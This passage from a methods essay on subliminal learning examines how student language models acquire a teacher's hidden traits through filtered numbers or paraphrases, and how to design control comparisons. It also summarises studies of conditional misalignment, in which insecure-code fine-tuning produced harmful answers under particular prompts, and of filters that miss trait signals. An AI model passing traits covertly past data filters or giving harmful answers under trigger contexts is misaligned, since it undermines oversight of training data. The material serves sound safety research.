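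It does limit explanations that depend on particular long numbers. The number 087 can't appear in a list of single digits, so no three-digit number is necessary for transmission. A supporter of entanglement could reply that Qwen processes 087 as separate digits anyway, and that the entanglement involves those digits.

Because log-odds ratios depend on the baseline, the control students' rates for each length should accompany them. (This effect of length on training is separate from its effect on scoring, described earlier.)

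### Repetition and position in the teacher's own training

When a teacher acquires its preference from fine-tuning on documents, the number and position of the statements about that preference matter. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on synthetic web pages, encyclopaedia entries and similar texts with passing mentions that people love bears. The student models generated their own continuations of ordinary text and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The researchers filtered out continuations that named the animal.

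When the sentences about bears came at the start of each document rather than the end, teachers showed about the same preference for bears but passed on far less of it. This difference in transfer remained with as few as about 500 documents. Writing the sentences in the first person strengthened the teacher's preference but weakened the transfer.

Repetition had a more predictable effect. Transfer fell steadily as the researchers deleted the sentences from 50%, 75% and 87.5% of the documents, and it was almost zero when no document contained them. The teacher's own preference changed little until fewer than a quarter of the documents contained them. Two teachers can therefore give the same answers about their favourite animal and still transmit different amounts. An experimenter who compares bears with owls, for example, should match the number, position and voice of these sentences across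 the documents, as well as the teachers' preference scores.

### When position is the trait

Position can also be the trait itself, whereas in the experiments above it either interferes with the measurement or carries the signal. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* tested whether a teacher's preference for one answer letter in multiple-choice questions would pass to students through data that doesn't refer to it. It did in seven of eight models, with shifts towards the letter ranging from less than 0.2 percentage points to about 10. In Qwen2.5 7B, the geometry of token entanglement predicted which letters transferred most strongly. This gives some support to Zur and colleagues' idea, although a multiple-choice question has only a few letters to rank.

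This trait demands particular care with the layout of the questions. If the options always run from A to D, a student that chooses C more often may have acquired a liking for the letter or for the third place. It may also have become better at questions whose correct answer happens to be C. The four-prompt rotation above handles all of this if one of the four options is correct, because each option then appears under every letter and in every place. The experimenter just reads the results differently. For an owl preference, the aim is to average out the pull of letters and positions and keep $\theta_{\text{owl}}$. For a letter preference, the aim is to average out the content and the position and keep

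$$\lambda_{C}^{\text{student}} - \lambda_{C}^{\text{control}}$$

The control student is essential because the original model probably has its own letter bias, and fine-tuning on any numbers might change it. Both students should answer the same questions in the same layouts.

The smallest shifts are also hard to measure. If both students choose C about a quarter of the time, and each answer is an independent draw, the standard error of the difference between their rates is

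$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.25 \times 0.75}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of answers from each student. A shift of 10 points is twice this standard error with only 150 answers, while a shift of 0.2 points needs 375,000. Reading the probabilities of the letters directly, and comparing the two students question by question, removes the sampling noise and should bring the number down considerably.

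## Control students for a claim of transmission

If a student names owls more often than the original model did, training changed it, but the teacher's preference for owls may not be the cause. Fine-tuning on any list of numbers can change which animal a model names as its favourite, and so can fine-tuning on numbers from a teacher with any emphatic system prompt. Ruling out each of these causes requires a different control student.

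### What each comparison removes

| Compare the owl student with | What the comparison removes |
|---|---|
| The original model | The preference that the model already had |
| A student of randomly generated numbers | The effect of training on number lists at all |
| A student of a neutral teacher | The model's own habits when it writes numbers |
| A student of an eagle-loving teacher | The effect of a prompt about loving some animal |
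| A student from another model family | Leaked meaning, if only the teacher's own family acquires the trait |

In an invented example, the original model answers "owl" 5% of the time. Students trained on randomly generated numbers answer "owl" 4% of the time, compared with 3% for students trained on a neutral teacher's numbers, 6% for an eagle-loving teacher's and 12% for an owl-loving teacher's. The owl student is seven points above the original model and nine above the neutral teacher's student. Three of those nine points come from having a teacher that loves some animal, and the other six come from the love of owls. An eagle-loving teacher might favour birds in general, which could make a single eagle student misleading, so it's safer to train students on numbers from teachers that love several other animals.

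The usual control is a neutral teacher, which often has no system prompt. The two teachers then differ in more than the owl, since only one has an emotional prompt about an animal. The original study's figure did include a bar for students of teachers prompted about other animals. Van der Weijden and colleagues note that this bar is near zero for all but one or two animals, but the figure's legend omits it, and they didn't reproduce that condition.

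Tang and colleagues added two useful controls in their work on small base models. The first was a set of random numbers that no model had generated. The second was a placebo teacher, which they used when they had fine-tuned the preference into the teacher with synthetic documents. The placebo teacher was the same base model fine-tuned on documents that don't mention animals. It controls for the effect of fine-tuning the teacher, which an untouched model can't do.

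They also scored each student on ten animals instead of one. Across four teacher animals and four Pythia models, the teacher's animal gained 29 to 47 percentage points over the control, while the other nine together lost one or two points. No other animal rose by more than 1.7 points in any combination, so a general fondness for animals doesn't explain the result.

Testing with no cue matters for every row of the table. If the evaluation prompt contained 087, a student's "owl" could come from the number prompt, from training or from both. (A chat model's default system prompt may still appear in both training and testing, which causes a separate problem.)

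### Training can also lower the answer

Some published results show how misleading the original model can be as the only comparison. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B students at many LoRA ranks and compared them with the original model. These are their rates of naming the teacher's animal, in percent, with the same system prompt in training and testing:

| Animal | Original model | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
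|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 10.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 46.3 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 21.4 | 13.5 | 2.1 |

At rank 64, the cat student says "cat" 10.6% of the time, barely more than the original model's 9.5%. This comparison can't show how much the teacher affected the student, because something in the training can push the rate far down. At rank 128, the rate is only 1.4%. If a control student at rank 64 also fell to about 1%, then the cat-loving teacher made "cat" roughly ten times as likely as it would otherwise have been. If the control stayed at 9.5%, the teacher had almost no effect. The same uncertainty applies to the wolf student at rank 2, whose rate fell from 8.9% before training to 1.0%.

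A control also helps when training damages the model. Tang and colleagues found that longer training increased transfer in Pythia-160M but made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. Control students had similar damage but didn't acquire the preference, so the damage alone can't explain the transfer.

### The Zurich replication

Van der Weijden and colleagues compared their students with matched controls in a replication that covered about 1,094 combinations of model, task, trait and seed. They tested Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B. For each trait, they cut 30,000 of the teacher's completions to 10,000 and trained five students that differed only in their training seed, which set the initial LoRA weights and the order of the examples. They trained control students in the same way, but on completions the same model generated without a system prompt. Every student was trained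 at LoRA rank 8 for three passes through the data and answered 50 questions 100 times each.

Qwen showed the largest effect, Gemma a smaller one and Ministral almost none. The traits included favourite actors, animals and politicians. Actors seemed to transfer somewhat more strongly than animals, but the difference wasn't significant.

The teachers also continued real chess openings, writing moves instead of numbers. Chess moves transmitted the traits more weakly than numbers did, especially in Qwen. The filter checked the moves' notation but not their legality, and the models rarely wrote fully legal continuations, so illegal moves in the data may partly explain the weaker transmission.

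For three of Qwen's ten animals (elephants, dogs and tigers), students of teachers that loved the animal named it less often than control students did. The effect may really be reversed for these animals, but each result comes from a single dataset. All five students for a trait trained on the same 10,000 completions, so the error bars show variation between training runs but don't measure how much a second dataset from the same teacher would change the result.

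That omission could be serious. Nief and colleagues generated six datasets per condition and found that the choice of dataset explained most of the variation in subliminal learning, with the training seed mattering much less. Write $\sigma_D^2$ for the variance between datasets and $\sigma_T^2$ for the variance between training runs on one dataset. With one dataset and five runs, the variance of the average is

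$$\sigma_D^2 + \frac{\sigma_T^2}{5}$$

Suppose the standard deviation is 10 percentage points between datasets and 3 between training runs on the same dataset. The standard error calculated from the spread of five students trained on one dataset would be 1.3 points, but the true figure is about 10.1. Training one student on each of six datasets would reduce it to 4.3 with only one more run. The control also needs several datasets, because a single one that happened to raise students' preference for elephants would produce a negative result for elephants whatever the elephant-loving teacher wrote.

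The researchers treat each animal as one replication of the general effect and warn against reading any single interval as a significance test. The evidence is therefore stronger for the broad pattern across models than for the three reversals.

### Students that stop answering the question

Some of the reversals may be due to how replies were scored. Van der Weijden and colleagues used another model, Llama 3.1 8B, to judge whether each reply named a single animal as requested. About 99% of replies were valid for the original Qwen and its control students, compared with about 50% for students of animal-loving teachers. The judge put the rest in an "other" category, which includes replies that state the teacher's preference in the wrong format.

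The main score counts how often the target's name appears anywhere in a reply, so it combines several quantities:

$$R = \phi s + (1-\phi)m$$

Here $\phi$ is the share of valid replies, $s$ is the target's share of the valid replies, and $m$ is the share of invalid replies that contain the target's name. Suppose invalid replies never mention elephants, and a control student gives 99% valid replies, 10% of which name elephants. Its score is 9.9%. A student with the same preference but only 50% valid replies would score 5.0%. This log-odds shift of −0.74 would look like a negative effect on the preference for elephants.

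Invalid replies can also inflate the score. If 60% of them praise elephants, the same student scores 35%, although elephants are still only 10% of its valid answers. Such replies would be good evidence that something passed from the teacher, but they don't show that the student's answer to the question changed.

The published breakdown pools all ten animals, so it doesn't show whether the elephant, dog and tiger students were the ones that stopped answering. Scoring validity separately for each animal would settle this. Throwing away the invalid replies isn't enough, because the questions that still get valid replies may be unusual. An experimenter should report $\phi$, $s$ and $m$ for each group of students and check a sample of the judge's decisions by hand.

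Even valid answers need careful matching, because a search for the target word misses answers that are close to it in meaning. Nief and colleagues found that students of wolf-loving teachers often chose the wolverine, and students of dragonfly-loving teachers often liked bees.

Base models don't have this formatting problem when researchers read the animal's probability directly, but training can still degrade them. Tang and colleagues call a student degraded if it predicts ordinary text no better than a model that uses only token frequencies. In one set of experiments, the students that acquired the preference had lost more of their ability to predict ordinary text than their controls had, so using the same training procedure for both doesn't guarantee that they degrade equally.

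### Meaning that passes the filter

A control student trained on a neutral teacher's text can't rule out that the other student learned the trait from the meaning of its training data. If the owl teacher's data contains hints about owls and the neutral teacher's doesn't, the owl student will do better than its control because of those hints. Number lists are useful partly because a filter can reject everything except digits and separators, whereas filtering prose requires judging its meaning.

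Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tried to fix the meaning in advance by asking OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano for faithful paraphrases of sentences on subjects such as microscopes and software. One teacher had a system prompt about loving an animal, and the other had none. The researchers kept only paraphrases that a judge model scored above 0.95 for faithfulness, and removed any with words linked to the animal. A second judge rejected about 2% of the paraphrases that had passed.

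Students trained on 10,000 of the surviving paraphrases. Students of the dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of the neutral teacher did, and students of the eagle-loving teacher chose eagles 11.1 points more often. The increases for elephants and wolves were less than three points. The increase for owls was 3.6 points, but it wasn't statistically significant.

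In the second experiment, the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased insults about dolphins, such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies". Its students still chose dolphins 18.1 points more often than the neutral teacher's students. For eagles, the difference was 12.8 points. The neutral teacher paraphrased the same kind of insults, and its students chose dolphins barely more often than the original model (34.4% against 31.8%). So training on thousands of mentions of dolphins wasn't enough to cause the preference. The neutral teacher's paraphrases are a stricter control than neutral text on another subject, because they match how often the animal appears.

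The insults also make leaked affection less likely, but they don't exclude it. Gisler and colleagues checked the paraphrases that the second judge flagged and found that seven had softened or reversed a dolphin insult, about 0.3% of the accepted ones. But both judges looked at one paraphrase at a time, so a slight bias in word choice across 10,000 paraphrases could pass every check, just as a classifier that sees one list at a time can miss a rare number.

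The filter may also have selected different sentences for the two teachers. If a dolphin-loving teacher softens the harshest insults and the judge rejects those paraphrases, its students train on milder insults than the control students do. Using only sentences for which both teachers produced an acceptable paraphrase would prevent this. The study's confidence intervals measure variation between questions, so they can't show how much a newly trained student would differ. This limitation matters most for the effects of two or three points.

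Meaning can also reach the student through the training loss, even when the text is clean. Tang and colleagues trained some students on soft labels, the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. These include the probability of "bear" at each position, even if the text never mentions a bear. A bear-loving teacher ranked bear-related tokens among its ten most likely over a hundred times as often as the untrained model did. When the researchers limited training to the teacher's ten most likely tokens and removed 43 animal-name tokens from the loss, transfer dropped sharply but stayed above the control level when the teacher and student started from the same model.

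That result makes the choice of training target important, because soft labels may teach a student about the animal directly, whereas sampled numbers give it only the numbers. Filtering the text is therefore a much weaker safeguard for soft labels than for sampled numbers.

### Students from another model family

If the data contains an ordinary hint about owls, a student from another model family should be able to learn it too. If only students from the teacher's own family acquire the preference, such a hint is a less likely explanation. The test is informative only if the second family can acquire the trait from a teacher of its own. For example, a Ministral student learning nothing from a Qwen teacher would be weak evidence against a hint, because Ministral learned almost nothing from its own teachers.

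Cross-family transfer is harder to interpret. Tang and colleagues report that two groups, Draganov and colleagues and Aden-Ali and colleagues, found it with filtered prose. Gisler and colleagues say that associations with the trait survived the filter in Draganov's data, so leaked meaning may explain that result.

But Tang and colleagues also found transfer between families when the training data were only numbers. They trained thousands of students under many settings and counted how many scored above the highest matched control. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures but similar tokenizers, 774 students did. That was 14% of the runs, and their typical gain was 2.5 percentage points. When the researchers shuffled the treatment and control labels, the count exceeded 229 only 5% of the time. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of runs beat the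 highest control, and the typical gain among them was 35.3 points.

Cross-family transfer doesn't prove that meaning leaked, unless the numbers have a meaning that both families share. It also shows that a shared starting point isn't necessary, although it helps a lot. For soft labels, some of the cross-model effect looks like direct leakage, because removing the animal names from the loss eliminated almost all transfer from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M.

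Models said to have different initialisations need checking too. Tang and colleagues planned to use published Pythia variants that supposedly started from different random weights. The saved checkpoints differed from the original model at step 0 but matched it exactly at step 1. The variants had all trained from the same starting weights, so Tang and colleagues had to retrain two models themselves. Anyone who trusted the labels could have reported transfer between different initialisations without having tested it.

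### Reading the numbers without training on them

Another comparison uses the teacher's data without training on it. The experimenter puts the owl-loving teacher's number lists in the original model's context window and asks for its favourite animal, then repeats the test with a neutral teacher's lists and compares the answers. This is close to subliminal prompting, except that the prompt contains real teacher data instead of an instruction to love a number.

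If the model names owls more often when the owl teacher's lists are in its prompt, it can pick up the signal through its existing associations. A student might then be learning to behave as if it had just read such lists. If putting the lists in the prompt has no effect but training on them does, the trait depends on the change to the weights.

The second conclusion holds only if the prompt and the training set contain the same amount of data. A list of ten three-digit numbers takes about 40 tokens in Qwen, including the separators, so 10,000 lists would take about 400,000 tokens, not counting the requests that came before them. A prompt with 200 lists would contain 2% of what the student trained on. The fair comparison is with students trained on the same 200 lists. If those students don't acquire the preference either, the test can't show whether reading the lists has a different effect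 from training on them.

### What a null result leaves open

Suppose the prompt about 087 raises the probability of "owl" in some model, but a student of that model doesn't pick up the preference of an owl-loving teacher. The frozen model may still have a specific association between 087 and owls that plays no part in training, so the student's result doesn't show that the prompt's effect was only salience. Testing whether the effect was salience requires other prompts, such as the same sentence with random numbers in place of 087.

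Researchers can make the same mistake when they compare training studies. If a student answers with no cue and does better than a matched control, prompt salience can't explain the result. A later failure in another model may limit how general that result is, but it doesn't mean the result was a prompt effect.

Null results in this field also depend heavily on the setup. Nief and colleagues saw almost no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1 8B, while Blank and colleagues report it in the same model. Nief and colleagues set the LoRA scaling factor $\alpha/r$ to 1, while Blank and colleagues set it to 4 ($\alpha = 32$ at rank 8). The two groups also tested different sets of animals. Either difference might explain the disagreement, and so might the datasets.

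Transfer can fail because of the teacher. Morgulis and Hewitt prompted teachers in four models and got meaningful transfer in only one, Qwen. When they installed the preference with a trained steering vector instead, it transferred in all four, including a Llama model. The students were therefore able to learn the preference, but the prompted teachers' numbers apparently carried too weak a signal. The way the teacher's tokens are sampled also affects transfer. Nief and colleagues found that cat preferences transferred best when the teacher always wrote its most likely token, while eagle preferences transferred better at higher temperatures.

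Tang and colleagues separated the teacher's role from the student's by pairing teachers and students from different stages of Pythia's original training. Teachers made from the model at step 85,000 transmitted their preference better to later versions of the model than to the step-85,000 version. Testing these teachers only with step-85,000 students would have suggested that the teachers' numbers carried little signal, when much of the problem was the students. So Ministral's null result could come from a weak teacher, an unresponsive student or training settings that don't suit the model. Training Ministral students on a steered teacher's numbers would be a good next test.

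### Low rank and full fine-tuning

Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning a LoRA artifact because it rises and then falls as the rank grows, and disappears when training updates all the weights. Blank and colleagues agree about full fine-tuning, and add that an adaptive optimizer such as Adam is necessary. Morgulis and Hewitt reject both requirements. The four studies that bear on this used different teachers:

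| Study | Teacher | LoRA with plain SGD | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nief and colleagues | Prompted | Similar to AdamW | No transfer |
| Blank and colleagues | Prompted | No transfer | No transfer |
| Morgulis and Hewitt | Steered | Transfer | Transfer with Adam |
| Tang and colleagues | Fine-tuned | At least as strong as AdamW | Transfer with SGD, none with AdamW |

SGD is the simplest way to train. It moves each weight in proportion to its gradient $g_i$, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Adam, of which AdamW is a variant, divides by the recent size of the gradient:

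$$\text{SGD: } -\eta\, g_i \qquad\qquad \text{Adam: } -\eta\, \frac{\bar g_i}{\sqrt{\overline{g_i^2}}}$$

The bars are running averages, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. If one weight has a gradient a hundred times as large as another's, SGD moves it a hundred times as far, while Adam moves the two by similar amounts. Blank and colleagues found that a small share of the LoRA weights have unusually large gradients. They argue that in SGD's updates, the changes to these weights outweigh the part that carries the trait.

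Their own follow-up weakens the claim that the optimizer must adapt to each weight. They froze the 10% of weights that Adam would have slowed down most, trained the rest with a single shared scale, which is essentially plain SGD, and still got subliminal learning. The result also supports their explanation of what goes wrong with SGD.

The learning rate probably explains much of the disagreement. Tang and colleagues tried many learning rates for each method, and the best one for SGD was several hundred times the best one for AdamW. An experimenter who used a typical AdamW learning rate with SGD would see no transmission. But Blank and colleagues tried to reproduce another group's successful SGD setting and couldn't, so the learning rate may not explain all of the disagreement.

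The evidence is now clearly against the idea that transfer requires a particular optimizer. Three groups report transfer with SGD, and Tang and colleagues trained a matched control for every seed. They also chose the learning rate on one set of questions and reported the result on another, which avoids reporting a learning rate's score on the same questions where it may have done well by chance. Morgulis and Hewitt's evidence is a little weaker because their main comparison of SGD and full fine-tuning includes the original model but no control student trained in the same way, although their own definition of transfer requires one.

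Full fine-tuning is less settled. In Pythia-160M, full fine-tuning with SGD transferred the preference, but more weakly than LoRA. AdamW gave no transfer at any of eight learning rates, even when it damaged the model's general ability as much as SGD did. The SGD result shows that low rank isn't necessary, but it comes from a very small base model after 20 passes through the data, with considerable damage to its predictions of ordinary text.

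Nobody in these four studies transferred a prompted teacher's preference to a 7- or 8-billion-parameter chat model by full fine-tuning, which may need more data. Tang and colleagues cite work by Feng in which full fine-tuning stayed at baseline at every learning rate with 10,000 examples and succeeded only with far more. Morgulis and Hewitt add that Feng found the effect at every LoRA rank after tuning the learning rate and the amount of data for each.

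Nief and colleagues used one learning rate, so the effect may fall at high ranks partly because that rate suits low ranks better. The rank at which the effect peaks is also uncertain. Their main figure shows the strongest eagle effect at rank 64, but their table of results for different system prompts shows 35.3% at rank 64 and 71.9% at rank 128. It therefore seems too strong to call the effect a "LoRA artifact" in general, although rank will probably matter a great deal in any repeat of the usual experiment with 10,000 examples.

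## Traits that appear only under the training prompt

Training can give a student a trait that appears only in a familiar context. The student may then name wolves far more often than its control under the system prompt used in training, but no more often under another, so dependence on a prompt doesn't disprove transmission.

### Why a trait can depend on the prompt

The student never sees the teacher's prompt about wolves, but it usually has a system prompt of its own during training, such as the default one that introduces the model as Qwen. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, write the fine-tuning loss in a form that shows what this prompt does. Averaged over the teacher's possible replies, and ignoring the filter, the loss is

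$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \text{constant} + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, s_{\text{train}})\big)$$

Here $x$ is a request for numbers, $p_0$ is the original model, $s^*$ is the teacher's prompt and $s_{\text{train}}$ is the student's. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the student's distribution over replies is from the teacher's, and is zero when they match. Training therefore teaches the student to write numbers under its own prompt as the original model would under the teacher's prompt about wolves.

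The loss is computed only with $s_{\text{train}}$ as the system prompt. A student that changes only under $s_{\text{train}}$ can reach the same loss as one that changes under every prompt, so the training objective does not favour a trait that appears under every prompt.

The definition of transmission needs only a small change to allow for this. All three models have to answer under the same context $c$:

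$$p_S(a \mid q, c) > p_0(a \mid q, c) \quad \text{and} \quad p_S(a \mid q, c) > p_C(a \mid q, c)$$

If both hold under the training prompt and neither holds under an empty prompt, the student acquired the trait, but only for that context.

### Wolves under three prompts

Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B students on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers with three different system prompts, and tested every student with all three. The Qwen and ChatGPT prompts differ only in the names of the model and its maker. The third prompt is empty. At LoRA rank 8, the students named the wolf in these percentages of their answers:

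| Training prompt | Tested with Qwen | Tested with empty | Tested with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.8 | 12.9 | 18.8 |
| Empty | 1.6 | 19.9 | 18.0 |
| ChatGPT | 0.9 | 13.0 | 97.9 |

In each column, the student trained with that column's prompt has the highest rate. The student trained with the ChatGPT prompt is the extreme case, scoring 97.9% with that prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's. At rank 32, the student trained with the Qwen prompt scored 50.4% with it and 12.9% with the empty prompt.

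The model seems to say "wolf" fairly often when a prompt introduces it as ChatGPT. The row for the student trained with an empty prompt shows the gap between the Qwen and ChatGPT prompts described earlier, but the student trained with the Qwen prompt scores almost the same under the ChatGPT prompt, 18.8%. Read alone, the first row could be mistaken for evidence that the ChatGPT prompt had brought out a hidden trait.

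The other columns show the same kind of agreement. Under the empty prompt, the two students that weren't trained with it score 12.9% and 13.0%. So the 12.9% for the student trained with the Qwen prompt is probably the model's usual rate under an empty prompt, not a weakened form of the student's trait.

### The missing baselines

The untrained model's rate under each prompt would show how much the prompts alone affect the rate. Nief and colleagues give only one untrained rate for wolves, 8.9%, and don't state which system prompt they used to measure it. The effects of the prompt and the training therefore cannot be fully separated.

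The 8.9% baseline for the main experiments was probably measured with the default Qwen prompt, which those experiments used. If so, students trained with the other two prompts fell from 8.9% to about 1% when tested with the Qwen prompt. Training with one prompt would then have changed the answers under another, so the rates of students trained with other prompts would be poor substitutes for the untrained model's.

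Hu and colleagues report untrained rates for two of the prompts in the same model. Before training, the model named the target animal in 4% of answers with an empty prompt and 5% with the default one, averaged over cats, dogs, eagles and owls. This doesn't fill the gap, because it leaves out wolves and the ChatGPT prompt, and large shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in an average over four animals. The experimenter could fill the gap without new training by removing the LoRA adapters (the small trained additions to the weights) and asking the usual questions under each prompt.

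### Whether the teacher's animal matters

Even with untrained rates for every prompt, interpreting the 97.9% would require a control student. The tables include no students of a neutral teacher, so training on *any* teacher's numbers under the ChatGPT prompt might make this model say "wolf".

The results for other animals make this a real possibility. At rank 8, students of the cat-, eagle- and owl-loving teachers that were trained and tested with the ChatGPT prompt named their teacher's animal in 0.6%, 5.6% and 0.6% of answers. All three rates are lower than those of students trained with another prompt and tested with this one, so some other answer must have become more common. If that answer was the wolf, little of the 97.9% comes from a love of wolves. The wolf was already the most common of these four animals under the ChatGPT prompt. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language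 Models* (2026) reports that even training without any preference can shift a trait's probability, and that the trait's initial probability strongly predicts this instability. A quick check would be to count how often the other students named the wolf.

The published figures partly answer whether the teacher's animal mattered under the Qwen prompt. If it made no difference, all the students trained and tested with that prompt would answer alike, and their rates for different animals could not add up to more than 100% unless many answers named two animals. At rank 128, the rates were 1.4% for cats, 71.9% for eagles, 13.5% for owls and 37.1% for wolves, which add up to 124%. The students must therefore have differed because of their teachers or because of chance differences between their datasets.

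The same sum for the ChatGPT prompt at rank 8 is 105%, which is close enough to 100% that a general drift towards wolves could nearly account for it.

### The two-by-two comparison

The remedy is to test trait students and control students both with and without the context. The control students need the same system prompt in training as the trait students, and numbers from a neutral teacher. Write $Y$ for the score, $S$ for the trait students, $C$ for the controls, and 1 or 0 for whether the test includes the context. The difference of differences is

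$$\delta = (Y_{S1} - Y_{C1}) - (Y_{S0} - Y_{C0})$$

The first bracket is the effect of the teacher's trait in the familiar context, and the second is its effect elsewhere. If the ChatGPT prompt raises every student's rate of saying "wolf" by the same amount, that amount cancels, and $\delta$ measures how much the trait's effect depends on the context.

The student may have acquired a trait from the teacher even when $\delta$ is zero. If both brackets equal 20 points, for example, the trait shows equally in either context. The experimenter should therefore report both brackets as well as $\delta$.

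The size of $\delta$, and even its sign, can depend on the scale. Here is an invented example:

| | Without the context | With the context |
|---|---|---|
| Control student | 1% | 40% |
| Trait student | 5% | 60% |
| Difference in percentage points | 4 | 20 |
| Difference in log-odds | 1.65 | 0.81 |

In percentage points, $\delta$ is +16, so the trait appears to depend on the context. In log-odds, $\delta$ is −0.84, which means that training shifted the answer less in the familiar context than outside it. Log-odds are the better measure here because the context had already made the answer common. Figures like these support a claim of transmission in both contexts, but not a claim that the trait needs the context.

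In the wolf table, which student scores higher depends on the test prompt. When tested with the Qwen prompt, the student trained with that prompt scores 20.8% and the student trained with the ChatGPT prompt scores 0.9%. When tested with the ChatGPT prompt, they score 18.8% and 97.9% respectively. Because this reversal doesn't depend on the scale, it is good evidence that the training prompt and the test prompt interact. However, both students had a wolf-loving teacher, so it doesn't isolate the teacher's contribution.

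Because the same student answers in both contexts, the experimenter can subtract one score from the other for each student and then compare the two groups. With $n_S$ trait students and $n_C$ controls, each trained on a separate dataset, the standard error of $\delta$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_S^2}{n_S} + \frac{s_C^2}{n_C}}$$

where $s_S$ and $s_C$ are the standard deviations of those differences within each group. Anything that raises a student's score equally in both contexts drops out, so $\delta$ may be more precise than the separate scores.

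A number cue can also serve as the context. Students in these experiments train on number lists, so "You love the number 087" may slightly resemble their training data. If the cue increases the likelihood of "owl" more in students of an owl-loving teacher than in controls, the training changed how the students respond to the cue.

### Two-by-two results for other traits

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of this kind on a more serious trait. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. This didn't seem to happen when the training requests explained that the insecure code was for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching.

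The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on those explained requests and tested it on ordinary questions with and without a similar educational wording. Harmful answers were close to zero without the wording and averaged 7.1% with it. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero both times. With seven training runs in each group, $\delta$ is about seven percentage points. (Its size in log-odds depends on exactly how close to zero the other three rates are.)

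The requests for secure code had no educational explanation, so only one group was trained on that wording. A stricter control would be a model trained to write secure code for the same explained requests. It would separate the effect of the code from the effect of wording used in training. The result also varies by model, since GPT-4o gave harmful answers only 0.3% of the time with the educational wording.

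Another of their experiments includes results for the untrained model under every prompt, which the wolf table lacks. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that called it malicious and evil, then tested it with harmless system prompts, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The trained model gave harmful answers under several of these prompts, but the untrained model and one trained on secure code did not, so the prompts alone can't explain the harmful answers.

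A prompt can bring out a trait without matching the training prompt in wording or even in meaning. Some models learned a persona under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They almost never showed it without a system prompt, but some did when told never to adopt unexpected characters. How often similar prompts brought out the persona varied greatly between training runs, from 0% to 90% for one prompt, so testing a single student can't show which contexts will bring out a trait.

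All of these experiments show that training can tie behaviour to a context, but they aren't examples of subliminal learning, because the training data openly contains the bad code or the persona.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, found that whether student models showed their teacher's animal preference depended on the prompt. The teachers wrote step-by-step answers to mathematics and common-sense questions, and the researchers filtered out references to the animal. When asked the usual questions about their favourite animal, the students rarely named the teacher's favourite. They named it more often when the question also told them to reason and answer inside labelled tags, as the training prompts had.

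Students of a neutral teacher took the test with the same added instruction, so the instruction alone probably doesn't explain the result. The published comparison omits the neutral students' scores without the instruction, but this matters little. Those scores can't be below zero, and the trait students' scores without the instruction were low, so the second bracket of $\delta$ can't be large and positive.

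### Switching the training on and off within a prompt

Researchers can apply a LoRA adapter to some tokens and not others. Nief and colleagues used this to find where in the prompt the training has its effect. They trained their student models with the default Qwen prompt and asked them questions under the same prompt.

Cat and eagle students kept most of their preference when the adapters were switched on only at the "Qwen" tokens and the original weights processed everything else, including the question and the answer. The adapters' changes to the computation at those few tokens are therefore sufficient for most of the effect. Later tokens must pick up these changes through attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text.

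The reverse test switched the adapters off at "Qwen" and left them on everywhere else. The preference almost disappeared, which suggests the computation at "Qwen" is also necessary. This conclusion is weaker because the remaining adapters might interfere with each other. Nief and colleagues note that a smaller set of adapters elsewhere might still produce the preference.

Adapters in the feedforward layers, which process each token separately, were enough to produce the effect, even when switched on only at "Qwen" and only in the first half of the model. For adapters below rank 64, keeping only the largest component of each adapter's change to the weights, its first singular vector, also preserved most of the effect.

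These tests explain why the preference vanishes under another prompt, at least for this training setup. Without the word "Qwen" in the prompt, the trained computation has nothing to act on. The tests also help separate the effects of training from those of the prompt, because they switch the adapters on and off while keeping the prompt the same.

An empty system prompt contains no "Qwen" token, yet the wolf student trained with one still scored 19.9% when tested the same way, about seven points more than students trained with other prompts. The effect depended instead on the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the system prompt, the user's message and the reply. Switching the adapters on only at those markers reproduced the effect, while switching them on everywhere else did not. Training and testing without a chat template eliminated it. Nief and colleagues also claim transfer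 with an empty prompt for owls, but their table provides little evidence for it, since the highest rate is 1.9%, compared with 1.3% for the untrained model.

If the student stores the trait in tokens that training and testing share, adding more shared tokens should strengthen transmission. Hu and colleagues tested this by adding 16 random tokens or emojis to the student's system prompt in both stages, and transmission became much stronger. It even appeared in two Llama models that had shown very little with the usual method. Training only the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token in the model's input, also strengthened transmission, while training the same number of output weights had no comparable effect. For each dataset, they report results from the learning rate that changed behaviour most. This could exaggerate individual results, but it seems unlikely to explain such different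 outcomes.

### Moving the signal into another prompt

Activation patching copies internal values from one run of a model into another. Nief and colleagues copied values from a run with the adapters on and the Qwen prompt into a run with no adapters and the ChatGPT prompt. They copied only the feedforward outputs in the first half of the layers, at selected tokens.

Patching many different tokens, not just the model's name, made the preference appear in the second run. So "Qwen" seems to be needed to produce the signal but not to use it. Once the signal exists, the untrained model can turn it into an answer, even under a prompt that would never have produced it. Patching the last token before the reply didn't work, which implies that the signal has to reach later tokens through attention before it can affect the answer.

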